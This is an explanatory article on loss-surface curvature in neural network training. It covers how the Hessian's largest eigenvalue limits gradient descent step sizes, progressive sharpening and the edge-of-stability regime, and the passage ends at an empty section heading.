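# Loss curvature and the training of neural networks: how the Hessian's largest eigenvalues shape the path of gradient descent and other optimisers

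## Loss curvature and the largest stable step size

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, its weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The training loss, L(w), puts a number on the misfit. It averages a penalty over all the training examples: the squared error, say, or for classification the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeated small corrections. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and points in the direction of steepest increase, so each update moves the weights the opposite way:

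wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. A full-batch update computes the gradient over the whole training set. Most practical training instead uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. This estimate is noisier but takes less computation.

How far one can safely step depends on how fast the slope changes along the way, which is the curvature. For a function of many weights, the curvature is described by a matrix called the Hessian, H(w), whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. Its eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. An eigenvalue is positive where the loss bends upwards, negative where it bends downwards, and near zero where it is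 almost straight. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Researchers have used that word for several other quantities, often ones with a supposed link to generalisation. Here, it means only the largest eigenvalue and implies no such link, as in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021).

### The threshold on a quadratic loss

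Sharpness matters because it puts a ceiling on η. The ceiling already appears with a single weight and constant curvature, f(x) = ½ax² + bx + c with a > 0. The minimum lies at x* = −b/a and the slope at x is ax + b, so one step takes x to x − η(ax + b). Subtract x* from both sides and the result is

xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − x*)

Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. When a is below 1/η, this factor is between 0 and 1, and x approaches the minimum from one side. When a is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 0, so x overshoots the minimum but still ends up closer to it. At a = 2/η, x alternates between two points indefinitely. Above 2/η, the stability threshold of gradient descent, the factor is below −1 and each overshoot is larger than the last.

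On a quadratic in many dimensions, the Hessian is constant, and gradient descent follows the one-dimensional rule independently along each eigenvector, using that eigenvector's curvature. The whole run therefore diverges if the curvature along even one eigenvector exceeds the threshold of 2/η. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is 22.2, above both curvatures. Each step multiplies the error by −0.8 along the sharp direction and by 0.91 along the flat one, so after 20 steps about 1% of the initial error remains along the sharp direction and about 15% along the flat one. At η = 0.11 the threshold drops to 18.2, below the larger curvature. The flat direction converges a little faster, with a factor of 0.89, but the sharp direction's factor is −1.2, so the error along it grows 38-fold in 20 steps.

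The divergence can take a while to show in the loss. Suppose the run at η = 0.11 starts at distance 1 from the minimum along the flat direction and 0.01 along the sharp one. The loss falls for the first ten steps, because progress along the flat direction lowers it more than the growing oscillation along the sharp direction raises it. From the eleventh step on, the oscillation has the larger effect and the loss rises.

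In the same example, the sharpest direction limits the step size, which slows progress along the flattest direction. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures this mismatch and is 20 here. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives the best fixed step as 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures, which multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. For this quadratic, the best step is η ≈ 0.095 and the factor is about 0.905. That step is only about 5% below 0.1, the step at which the run stops converging.

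Neural network losses are not quadratic, but near any point w a second-order Taylor expansion approximates them by one:

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH(w)Δ

If the sharpness at w exceeds 2/η, gradient descent on this approximation would oscillate with growing amplitude along the top eigenvector, unless it starts with no component along that eigenvector, which has probability zero under random initialisation. Along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, the quadratic has no minimum, and gradient descent diverges at any positive step size.

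### The descent lemma

Textbook theory reaches the same number by a different road, one that does not need the loss to be quadratic. Suppose that no direction at any point has a curvature above some bound M. Textbooks call such a function M-smooth, or more often L-smooth or β-smooth. The loss then lies below a parabola of curvature M through the current point, and putting one gradient step into that bound gives

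L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(wₜ)‖²

This is the descent lemma, which Chewi states for η ≤ 1/M. In that range the bracket is at least ½, so each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². The bracket is positive for any step size below 2/M, so some decrease is still guaranteed there. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/M, which the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) therefore recommend as the learning rate.

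Replacing M with the local sharpness gives a practical rule that η should stay below 2/sharpness and, without better information, be set to 1/sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trace this advice to work by Yann LeCun and others in the 1990s.

The lemma requires the bound on sharpness to hold along the whole step, which the sharpness at the starting point does not guarantee. Textbooks usually impose the bound everywhere, but the proofs need it only near the path, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. The lemma also assumes the exact gradient, so it does not carry over directly to minibatch estimates. It does not require convexity, since only upward curvature can stop a step from lowering the loss. The condition easiest to miss is that the sharpness must stay fixed once η has been chosen to suit it. In neural networks,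 the sharpness typically rises until it reaches 2/η, and training continues there.

### Momentum, weight decay and gradient flow

Momentum methods add to each step a fraction β of the previous one, and this moves the threshold. In Polyak's version, also known as heavy-ball momentum, a velocity v accumulates the steps: vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ − η∇L(wₜ), then wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + vₜ₊₁. Along an eigenvector with curvature a, the error e obeys

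eₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηa)eₜ − βeₜ₋₁

At the edge of divergence, the error flips sign at every step but keeps the same size. Setting eₜ₊₁ and eₜ₋₁ both equal to −eₜ gives ηa = 2 + 2β, so the threshold is a = (2 + 2β)/η. Nesterov's version evaluates the gradient at wₜ + βvₜ, the point the weights would reach by momentum alone, and the same calculation gives a threshold of (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η).

The two formulas give very different limits despite their similar form. At the common setting β = 0.9, Polyak momentum is stable up to a curvature of 3.8/η, nearly twice the limit of plain gradient descent, while Nesterov momentum is stable only up to about 1.36/η. On the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1 at η = 0.11, these thresholds are 34.5 and 12.3, so Polyak momentum would converge and Nesterov momentum would diverge.

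Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero with strength γ, which adds γ to every curvature. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) show in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that this lowers the threshold of gradient descent to 2/η − γ.

Gradient flow has no threshold at all. It is the continuous path that gradient descent follows in the limit of infinitely small steps, the solution of

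dw/dt = −∇L(w)

where one step of size η counts as an amount η of time. By the chain rule the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L(w)‖², so along this path it can never rise. Gradient descent is the crudest numerical approximation to the flow, and the quadratic shows where the approximation fails. Over a time η the flow multiplies the error along a direction of curvature a by e^(−ηa), where gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηa. At η = 0.09 the two factors for the flat direction are 0.914 and 0.91, practically the same. For the sharp direction they are 0.17 and −0.8. Researchers who want the flow itself for a real network approximate it with a finer numerical integrator, such as the Runge-Kutta method.

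### Measuring sharpness

The Hessian of a large network is too big to write out. A network with 28 million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with some 780 trillion entries. Researchers instead compute the sharpness from products of the Hessian with vectors. For a given vector v, the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Automatic differentiation computes Hv by differentiating the number ∇L(w)ᵀv with respect to w, which takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes through the network.

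Some of the fast routines in current language models, including Flash Attention, lack the second derivatives that this requires. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use a finite difference instead. They compute the gradient at w + εv and at w − εv, subtract, and divide by 2ε. Rounding typically causes errors of around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. But the method needs only ordinary gradients, and they applied it to language models of up to 100 billion parameters.

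Power iteration estimates the sharpness from such products. It starts from a random vector y of length one, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate and yᵀHy approaches the sharpness. The iteration converges to the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, so the estimate fails if a negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than the sharpness. The other components fade at a rate that depends on the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first, so convergence is slow when the two are close. The random start also slows convergence, because in 28 million dimensions a random vector typically has an overlap of about 0.0002 with the top eigenvector. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues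 (2026) start instead from the top eigenvector of the previous training step, which has usually changed little, and need fewer than five products per step.

The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but combines all of them. After m products, it condenses H into an m × m matrix whose only nonzero entries are on and next to the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H and, together with a set of weights, give an estimate of how the rest are distributed. Accurate estimates take a lot of computation and memory. For a language model of 150 million parameters, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran 1,200 products per estimate and stored about 750 gigabytes of intermediate vectors across 16 graphics processors, which let them resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. Such demands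 have led Kalra and colleagues, among others, to use less demanding measures that need only evaluations of the loss.

### The shape of the spectrum

The spectrum, the full list of eigenvalues, is very uneven. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, estimated it for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several datasets. Almost all the eigenvalues are close to zero, and a few lie far from the rest, about one for each class in the data. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern only in networks with thousands of weights. A few eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of passes through the data, so training had not reached a minimum of the loss.

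Language models show something similar on a larger scale. Predicting the next token, or word fragment, is a classification problem with one class for each vocabulary entry. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 8,192. Runs at small and medium batch sizes had roughly that many large eigenvalues, followed by a long tail of eigenvalues that fell off as a power of their rank.

Part of this shape follows from the chain rule. Write fᵢ for the network's output on example i, a single number for simplicity, and ℓ for the penalty as a function of that output. Differentiating the loss twice gives

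H = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the Hessian the loss would have if the output depended linearly on the weights. For the squared error and the cross-entropy, it has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalue of H must come from the remainder. The remainder contains the curvature of the network's output as a function of the weights. For the squared error, its coefficient ℓ′ is the prediction error, so the remainder shrinks as the fit improves.

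The neural tangent kernel, a table of the inner products between the gradients ∇fᵢ and ∇fⱼ for every pair of training examples, is closely related to the Gauss-Newton matrix. For the squared error, the kernel divided by n has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the number of examples limits how many non-zero eigenvalues the matrix can have. With 50,000 images and ten outputs each, a Gauss-Newton matrix for VGG11 can have at most 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, less than 2% of the total. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) uses the same relationship between the kernel and the matrix to derive the spectra of linear networks.

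The Gauss-Newton matrix is usually a good stand-in for the full Hessian when estimating the stability threshold. Sharpness depends on the outlier eigenvalues, which in Papyan's measurements come from the Gauss-Newton matrix, while most of the bulk near zero comes from the remainder. This distinction mostly explains a seeming disagreement in the literature about whether the remainder can be dropped. Cohen and colleagues report that the Gauss-Newton term tends to dominate, whereas Papyan found that the remainder was never negligible and was sometimes the larger of the two.

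Meterez and colleagues also tested how long such a local approximation stays accurate. At intervals during training, they replaced the language model's loss with a quadratic based on the Gauss-Newton matrix at that point, and continued with the same optimiser. At a medium batch size, a quadratic built one fifth of the way through training predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for only 0.3% of the training budget, while one built nine tenths of the way through did so for 8.4%.

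## Progressive sharpening: why curvature rises during training

While a network's sharpness is below the stability threshold, it mostly rises as training goes on. Cohen and colleagues named this tendency progressive sharpening. It does not depend on finite steps, since the sharpness also rises along the path of gradient flow. Writing S(w) for the sharpness, the chain rule gives its rate of change on that path:

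dS/dt = −∇S(w)ᵀ∇L(w)

Sharpening therefore means that the direction that lowers the loss fastest also tends to lead towards higher curvature. Gradient descent does not have this effect on every loss. On a quadratic loss, the Hessian is constant, so ∇S is zero. Squared error is quadratic in the weights if the model's output is linear in them. When a network trained on squared error sharpens, the cause must therefore be the non-linear dependence of its output on its weights.

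### How much the sharpness rises

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated progressive sharpening in a small network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units. They trained it with the squared error on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At η = 2/600 the threshold was 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then kept rising, but it stayed below the threshold until the network classified 99% of the training images correctly. Since this run never became unstable, overshooting cannot have caused the rise.

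The effect was far larger in a standard network. When Cohen and colleagues used gradient flow to train a VGG image classifier on the whole of CIFAR-10, the sharpness climbed from about 6 to a peak of 2,227.6. A step size of 0.3 would have been stable at the start of that path, but at the peak the step size would have had to be below 0.0009.

They also found that, among tanh networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer, narrow networks sharpened more than wide ones. Networks with four hidden layers sharpened more than those with one, and larger subsets of CIFAR-10 produced more sharpening than smaller ones. For a shallow or wide network, or an easy task, the sharpness may rise so little that it is practical to use a step size small enough to stay stable throughout training.

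The effect of width agrees with a known limit. Under a certain scaling of the weights, an infinitely wide network fits its data while each weight hardly moves, so its output is effectively linear in the weights and its Hessian stays constant. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call these networks "lazy" because their hidden layers' responses to a given input barely change. On this view, sharpening accompanies the learning of new internal features. However, width predicts the amount of sharpening less reliably than depth or dataset size does. Cohen and colleagues measured its effect with the cross-entropy loss, and experiments by Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, suggest that the trend may not hold for the squared error.

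### The early dip and the late fall

The dip in sharpness at the start of training is usually slight, and Cohen and colleagues saw it more often with the squared error than with the cross-entropy. They found one exception to progressive sharpening when they trained a convolutional network with the squared error and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. The sharpness started high, dropped steeply and never returned to its initial value.

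A fall near the end of training is typical of the cross-entropy and has a different cause. Take two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let z be the network's score for an example. The product yz is the margin, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly and large when it does so confidently. The network gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−yz)), and the second derivative of the penalty with respect to z is

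ℓ″ = p(1 − p)

The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin, ℓ″, is 0.25 at a margin of zero but less than 0.007 at a margin of 5. It multiplies each example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Once the network classifies nearly every example correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss further just by scaling up the last layer. All the margins then grow in magnitude, and ℓ″ shrinks towards zero for each example.

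Cohen and colleagues checked this explanation on a network that distinguished aeroplanes from cars. Late in training, the sharpness and the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix both fell. When they left the ℓ″ factors out of that matrix, its top eigenvalue kept rising to the end. The network's output was therefore still becoming more sensitive to the weights, but ℓ″ was shrinking fast enough to lower the sharpness. With squared error, ℓ″ is constant, so larger margins do not reduce the sharpness in this way.

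The same factor can also raise the sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves this for a very small network trained with this two-class loss. From suitable initial weights and with a step size of at least 0.9, the margins move towards zero, ℓ″ grows, and the sharpness increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η. The set of active units stays the same throughout. The proof covers finite steps, but it relies on specially chosen initial weights and on a mechanism that the squared error lacks.

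### A model with two weights

For the squared error, one of the simplest losses that shows progressive sharpening is

L = ½(xy − 1)²

This is the loss of a two-layer linear network with one unit per layer and one training example, whose input and label are both 1. The weights are x and y, and the output is xy. Gradient flow moves them according to

dx/dt = (1 − xy)y,  dy/dt = (1 − xy)x

The Hessian has y² and x² on its diagonal and 2xy − 1 in both off-diagonal entries. If the weights start at x = y = 0.5, they stay equal as they rise towards 1. When both weights equal s, the eigenvectors are (1, 1), with curvature 3s² − 1, and (1, −1), with curvature 1 − s². The sharpness is the larger of these two curvatures.

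| s | Output | Loss | Curvature along (1, 1) | Curvature along (1, −1) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.281 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.065 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.018 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

So the sharpness dips from 0.75 to 0.5 before progressive sharpening raises it to 2. The two parts of the Hessian account for both changes. The Gauss-Newton part has the eigenvalue x² + y², which grows from 0.5 to 2 as the weights grow. The remainder has the eigenvalues ±(1 − xy), which shrink with the prediction error. At the start, the Gauss-Newton part has no curvature along the sharpest direction, (1, −1), so the sharpness comes entirely from the remainder and falls as the fit improves. Once the output passes ½, the growing Gauss-Newton part sets the sharpness.

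The point where the flow ends depends on a quantity that never changes along the way. From the two equations above,

d(x² − y²)/dt = 2xy(1 − xy) − 2xy(1 − xy) = 0

so the imbalance C = x² − y² keeps its initial value. Every point with xy = 1 is a minimum. There the determinant of the Hessian is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the sum of the diagonal entries, x² + y². Since (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4x²y², the sharpness of the minimum is

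S = √(C² + 4)

The flattest minimum, at x = y = 1, has a sharpness of 2, and minima further along the curve xy = 1 can be as sharp as one likes. Gradient flow does not search among them for a flat one or a sharp one, because the starting point has already settled which it will reach. (Finite steps change C slightly, which becomes important near the threshold.)

Whether the sharpness rises, and by how much, depends on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 0.1, it rises only from 4.09 to 4.46. From x = y = 2, where the output is four times too large, it falls from 11 to 2. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds similar behaviour in a larger solvable model, where sufficiently small initial weights lead to sharpening and large ones to flattening. Uneven noise in the labels can also cause sharpening in that model, but only under minibatch training.

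### Explanations based on growing weights

In the two-weight model the Gauss-Newton eigenvalue x² + y² changes at the rate 4xy(1 − xy). It grows as long as the output has the right sign but is too small. Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, extend this idea to any network that ends in a linear layer. They use the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel as the sharpness. In their measurements, the gradients with respect to the earlier layers account for most of the kernel, and every entry of that part contains the output weights A twice. The sharpness should therefore grow with ‖A‖². If the loss is the mean of (fᵢ − yᵢ)² over n examples, then under gradient flow

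d‖A‖²/dt = −(4/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)fᵢ

which is positive while the outputs are, on the whole, too small. In linear networks, deep fully connected networks and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, ‖A‖² and the sharpness rose and fell together at almost every step.

For non-linear networks, however, this link is an assumption. Li and colleagues prove sharpening only for two-layer linear networks under further conditions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* that these conditions are hard to verify and require extremely wide networks. Yoo and colleagues add that the proof covers only a limited interval and does not determine the final sharpness.

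Linear networks don't require a stand-in such as ‖A‖². Singh and colleagues show that, for two layers and inputs with equal variance in every direction, the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is proportional to the sum of the squared largest singular values of the two weight matrices, which is the matrix version of x² + y². They also attribute the early dip to the weights, which shrink while the output aligns with the labels and grow afterwards. The two-weight model behaves this way if x and y start with opposite signs. An early dip can therefore come from shrinking weights as well as from the shrinking remainder.

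Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2023) studied second-order regression models, whose output is a quadratic function of the weights, like the output xy of the two-weight model. They showed that sharpening occurs at initialisation, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits them with finding an explicit value towards which the top eigenvalue of the kernel rises. The second derivatives of the output are constant in these models but change in a deep network. Liu and colleagues consider the result only loosely related to progressive sharpening.

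Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025) cover the early fall, the sharpening and the edge of stability in a single fixed-point analysis of a two-layer linear network. A fixed-point analysis finds the states in which nothing would change and examines how paths move near them. In the two-weight model, the output f = xy and the eigenvalue λ = x² + y² are enough for this, because they obey

df/dt = (1 − f)λ,  dλ/dt = 4f(1 − f)

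Gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged when f = 1, which is a perfect fit, or when both weights are zero. A path that starts with small weights and a small positive output stays near the zero point for a while, and λ then grows until the fit is perfect. Kalra, He and Barkeshli also analyse what happens as the step size increases, up to chaotic motion. But according to Yoo and colleagues, this model does not reproduce the uneven but continuing fall in loss that real networks show at the edge of stability.

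### Predicting the final sharpness from the data

Yoo and colleagues bring in real data. Their model is a linear network with D layers and one unit in each hidden layer, trained with the squared error. With two layers, gradient flow conserves an imbalance between the layers, just as it conserves x² − y². They define the difficulty Q of a dataset as the sum Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ². Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of inputs, and the dᵢ are the components of the labels along the corresponding singular vectors. Q is also the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which an ordinary linear model would fit every label. If the layers start out balanced and the flow reaches zero loss, the final sharpness on their datasets is close to

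(σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and N the number of examples.

The factor σ₁²/N is the sharpness of an ordinary linear model on the same data. A two-layer network has to build a weight vector of length √Q as a product of two equally large layers, so the square of each layer's size must reach √Q, and this square multiplies the linear model's sharpness. Data that are harder to fit require larger weights.

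For photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, Q averages 0.22 with 100 images and 44 with 1,000, so the predicted sharpness of a two-layer network rises from 365 to 5,243. The formula also predicts that extra layers increase the sharpness only if Q is above 1. Yoo and colleagues also found this reversal in the effect of depth when they trained networks. Across random datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured sharpness was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network of width 2,048 and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network, but the absolute values did not match exactly. The formula predicts where the path ends but little about its shape, and it does not cover cross-entropy loss.

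Singh and colleagues reach a seemingly contrary result, that the sharpness of a balanced solution does not depend on the number of examples. They note that this disagrees with the measurements of Cohen and colleagues. The results differ because Singh and colleagues assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction. All the σᵢ² then grow in proportion to N, Q stays constant, and the analysis of Yoo and colleagues also gives no dependence on N. Real images vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, and Q grows as more examples force the network to use the weak directions.

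Singh and colleagues also question whether easy tasks sharpen less. In their theory, a dataset dominated by one class, which is intuitively easy, leads to a sharper solution. This held in a tanh network, but with raw inputs sharpness had no consistent relation to class balance, so the result is weak evidence against the trend that Cohen and colleagues observed.

Liu and colleagues isolate the effect of uneven inputs in a network with three weights. Its output is αβ₁x₁ + αβ₂x₂, and the target is x₂. The input x₁ has a larger variance, λ₁, than x₂ but no bearing on the target, much as the background colour of a photograph varies widely but has little to do with the class. To fit the target, αβ₂ must grow to 1, and α grows in the process. Because α also multiplies x₁, its growth raises the curvature along β₁, which is λ₁α² and stays within about 12% of the sharpness.

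Liu and colleagues prove that α rises at every step until ηλ₁α² reaches 1.5, and that the sharpness stays between 1.1/η and 1.7/η during this time. The theorem therefore covers only the last stretch before the threshold of 2/η. It also requires restricted starting points and a limit on the size of β₁.

### Whether the optimiser matters

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 4,096, using ten variants of SGD, most of them with some form of momentum, and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ upwards. Momentum applies each gradient repeatedly, so under Polyak momentum with β = 0.9, a gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would in plain SGD with the same step size η. Lee and Lee multiplied η by this factor to get an effective step size, and measured progress as the effective step size times the number of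 steps. On that scale, the loss and sharpness curves of the different optimisers almost coincided until each run approached its own threshold.

They conclude that the tendency to sharpen comes from the model and its data, while the optimiser determines how much sharpening occurs. They also argue that earlier work too readily assumed sharpening would occur, since it appears only when a run settles at a higher sharpness than it started with. This condition is close to a definition of sharpening. The condition fails when the step size is so small that 200,000 steps do not get far enough past the early dip, or so large that the threshold lies below the initial sharpness. Neither case contradicts Cohen and colleagues, who allow for an early dip and describe a tendency to sharpen only below the threshold.

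The overlap of the curves is the more informative finding because it supports using gradient flow to study sharpening, at least for large batches and optimisers without per-weight step sizes. But the overlap was observed on only one dataset, and it does not explain why the flow leads towards higher curvature.

### How far a general explanation exists

The explanation is fairly complete for linear networks. Fitting the data requires larger weights, and each layer's weights multiply the gradients of the other layers, so curvature grows as the weights do. Much of the evidence from non-linear networks is consistent with this explanation, including the close link between sharpness and the output weights and the correlation of 0.81 in tanh networks.

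Weight growth cannot fully explain the rise in sharpness, though. The VGG network whose sharpness rose about 350-fold used batch normalisation, which cancels any rescaling of the weights in the layer before it, so the growth of those weights does not by itself raise the curvature.

Simon and colleagues, including Jeremy Cohen, the first author of the 2021 experiments, wrote in April 2026 that progressive sharpening in realistic non-linear networks still lacked a quantitative explanation. The 2026 results on label noise and on margins add possible causes in special settings, but they do not predict how far sharpness will rise for a given architecture and dataset. Self-stabilisation, the leading account of how training continues at the stability threshold, therefore assumes that sharpness tends to rise.

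## The edge of stability in full-batch gradient descent

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, progressive sharpening raises the sharpness to this value at most practical step sizes, yet training continues. Cohen and colleagues called the resulting regime the "edge of stability". In this regime, the sharpness stays at or just above 2/η, and the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer stretches.

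At the edge, each step multiplies a small displacement along the top eigenvector by about −1, so the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the loss. These jumps grow for a while but remain bounded, as *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) stresses, whereas in a diverging run they would grow without limit.

A full-batch run computes the exact gradient at every step, so the ups and downs in the loss are not sampling noise. Training at the edge also differs from slow convergence, in which every step lowers the loss a little. At the edge, many steps raise the loss, although a smaller step from the same point would have lowered it. Meterez and colleagues describe the edge using the local quadratic approximation, on which gradient descent would diverge with a slightly larger η and converge with a slightly smaller one.

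### Earlier observations

Two groups had each seen one of the signs in 2018. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) trained a VGG-11 image classifier with full-batch gradient descent and evaluated the loss at ten points between each pair of successive iterates. After about 15 steps, the loss between two iterates dipped below its value at either one. Successive gradients soon pointed in nearly opposite directions. Xing and colleagues concluded that the weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley whose floor was steadily falling.

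Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, measured the sharpness of finished solutions. They trained small networks on 1,000 images with the squared error until the loss was below 0.0001, with five random starts per step size. The means were:

| Step size η | 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
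| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Stability only requires the sharpness to be below 2/η, so its closeness to that limit was surprising. Wu, Ma and E suggested that sharp minima might be more numerous than flat ones. Cohen and colleagues later attributed the result to progressive sharpening. That explanation also fits the one clear exception, FashionMNIST at η = 0.01, if the sharpness there never reached the limit of 200.

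In 2020 Jastrzębski and colleagues came close to predicting the full-batch behaviour from their work on minibatch training, but they ran no full-batch experiments.

### The experiments at the threshold

Cohen and colleagues took the small tanh network in which they had demonstrated progressive sharpening and trained it at η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, they began to track the position of the weights along the top eigenvector. This position oscillated with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts. For about 215 steps the oscillation was too small to stop the loss from falling. The loss then spiked, but it recovered and kept falling unevenly over the rest of the 1,000 steps they plotted.

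The delay is plausible because oscillations grow slowly near the threshold. At a constant sharpness of 202, each step would multiply the displacement by −1.02, so 215 steps would enlarge it about 70-fold.

The same pattern appeared at a range of step sizes. Each run followed the path of gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η for that run's step size, and left the path soon afterwards. With the squared error, the sharpness then stayed very slightly above 2/η. With the cross-entropy the gap was larger, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain why. At the smallest step size the sharpness never reached the threshold, but with the cross-entropy that run needed 3,700 steps to finish, compared with 1,000 at a larger step size.

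The sharpness levels off at the edge of stability because the step size caps it, not because the network has lost its tendency to sharpen. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training at η = 2/200 until the run was at the edge, then cutting the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only near the new threshold of 300. They got the same result with a second architecture and with both losses, except where training finished before the sharpness reached the new threshold.

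Momentum changes the limit on sharpness as the quadratic analysis predicts. In runs with Polyak or Nesterov momentum, the sharpness rose to the threshold for that method and value of β, then either levelled off just above it or oscillated around it. Temporary rises in the loss are a less reliable sign of instability in these runs, because momentum can cause them even when training is stable.

### How widely the pattern holds

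Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, using both losses. They also trained convolutional networks with batch normalisation, standard VGG and ResNet classifiers on all of CIFAR-10, and a small Transformer on Wikipedia text. In each case, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for some time.

The loss varied more between experiments than the sharpness did. In a 20-layer linear network, it fell steadily except for one brief blip. In a small network fitting a degree-5 polynomial, it fluctuated for a time without progress, then fell steadily to the end. In plain gradient descent, the level of the sharpness is therefore a more dependable sign of the edge of stability than the behaviour of the loss.

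In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, the instability sometimes began slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the kinks in the loss make the quadratic approximation poor even at tiny distances. For reasons they do not know, with batch normalisation and very small steps the sharpness at the iterates could level off below 2/η, even though the highest sharpness on the line between successive iterates did reach that threshold.

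Some runs also leave the edge, because the late fall in sharpness under the cross-entropy can make training stable again.

### The cost of staying stable

For standard networks, avoiding the edge is expensive. The VGG network whose sharpness peaked at 2,227.6 needs a fixed step size below about 0.000897 to remain stable throughout. Gradient flow took 14.91 units of time to classify 99% of the training images correctly. Each step of gradient descent covers η units, so a stable run needs at least

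14.91 / 0.000897 ≈ 16,622 steps

At η = 0.16, the same network reached 99% in 329 steps, about 50 times fewer. (One passage in the paper gives the time as 15.66, which would make the factor 53.)

The calculation assumes that a stable run follows gradient flow, which Cohen and colleagues confirmed for this network. For the ResNet, they had enough compute to follow the flow only as far as 43.2% accuracy. A stable run would have needed 26,923 steps to get there, about 270 times the 99 steps needed at η = 2.

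These figures apply to fixed step sizes. An alternative is to set η = 1/sharpness, so that the steps start large and shrink as the sharpness rises.

### The conflict with classical theory

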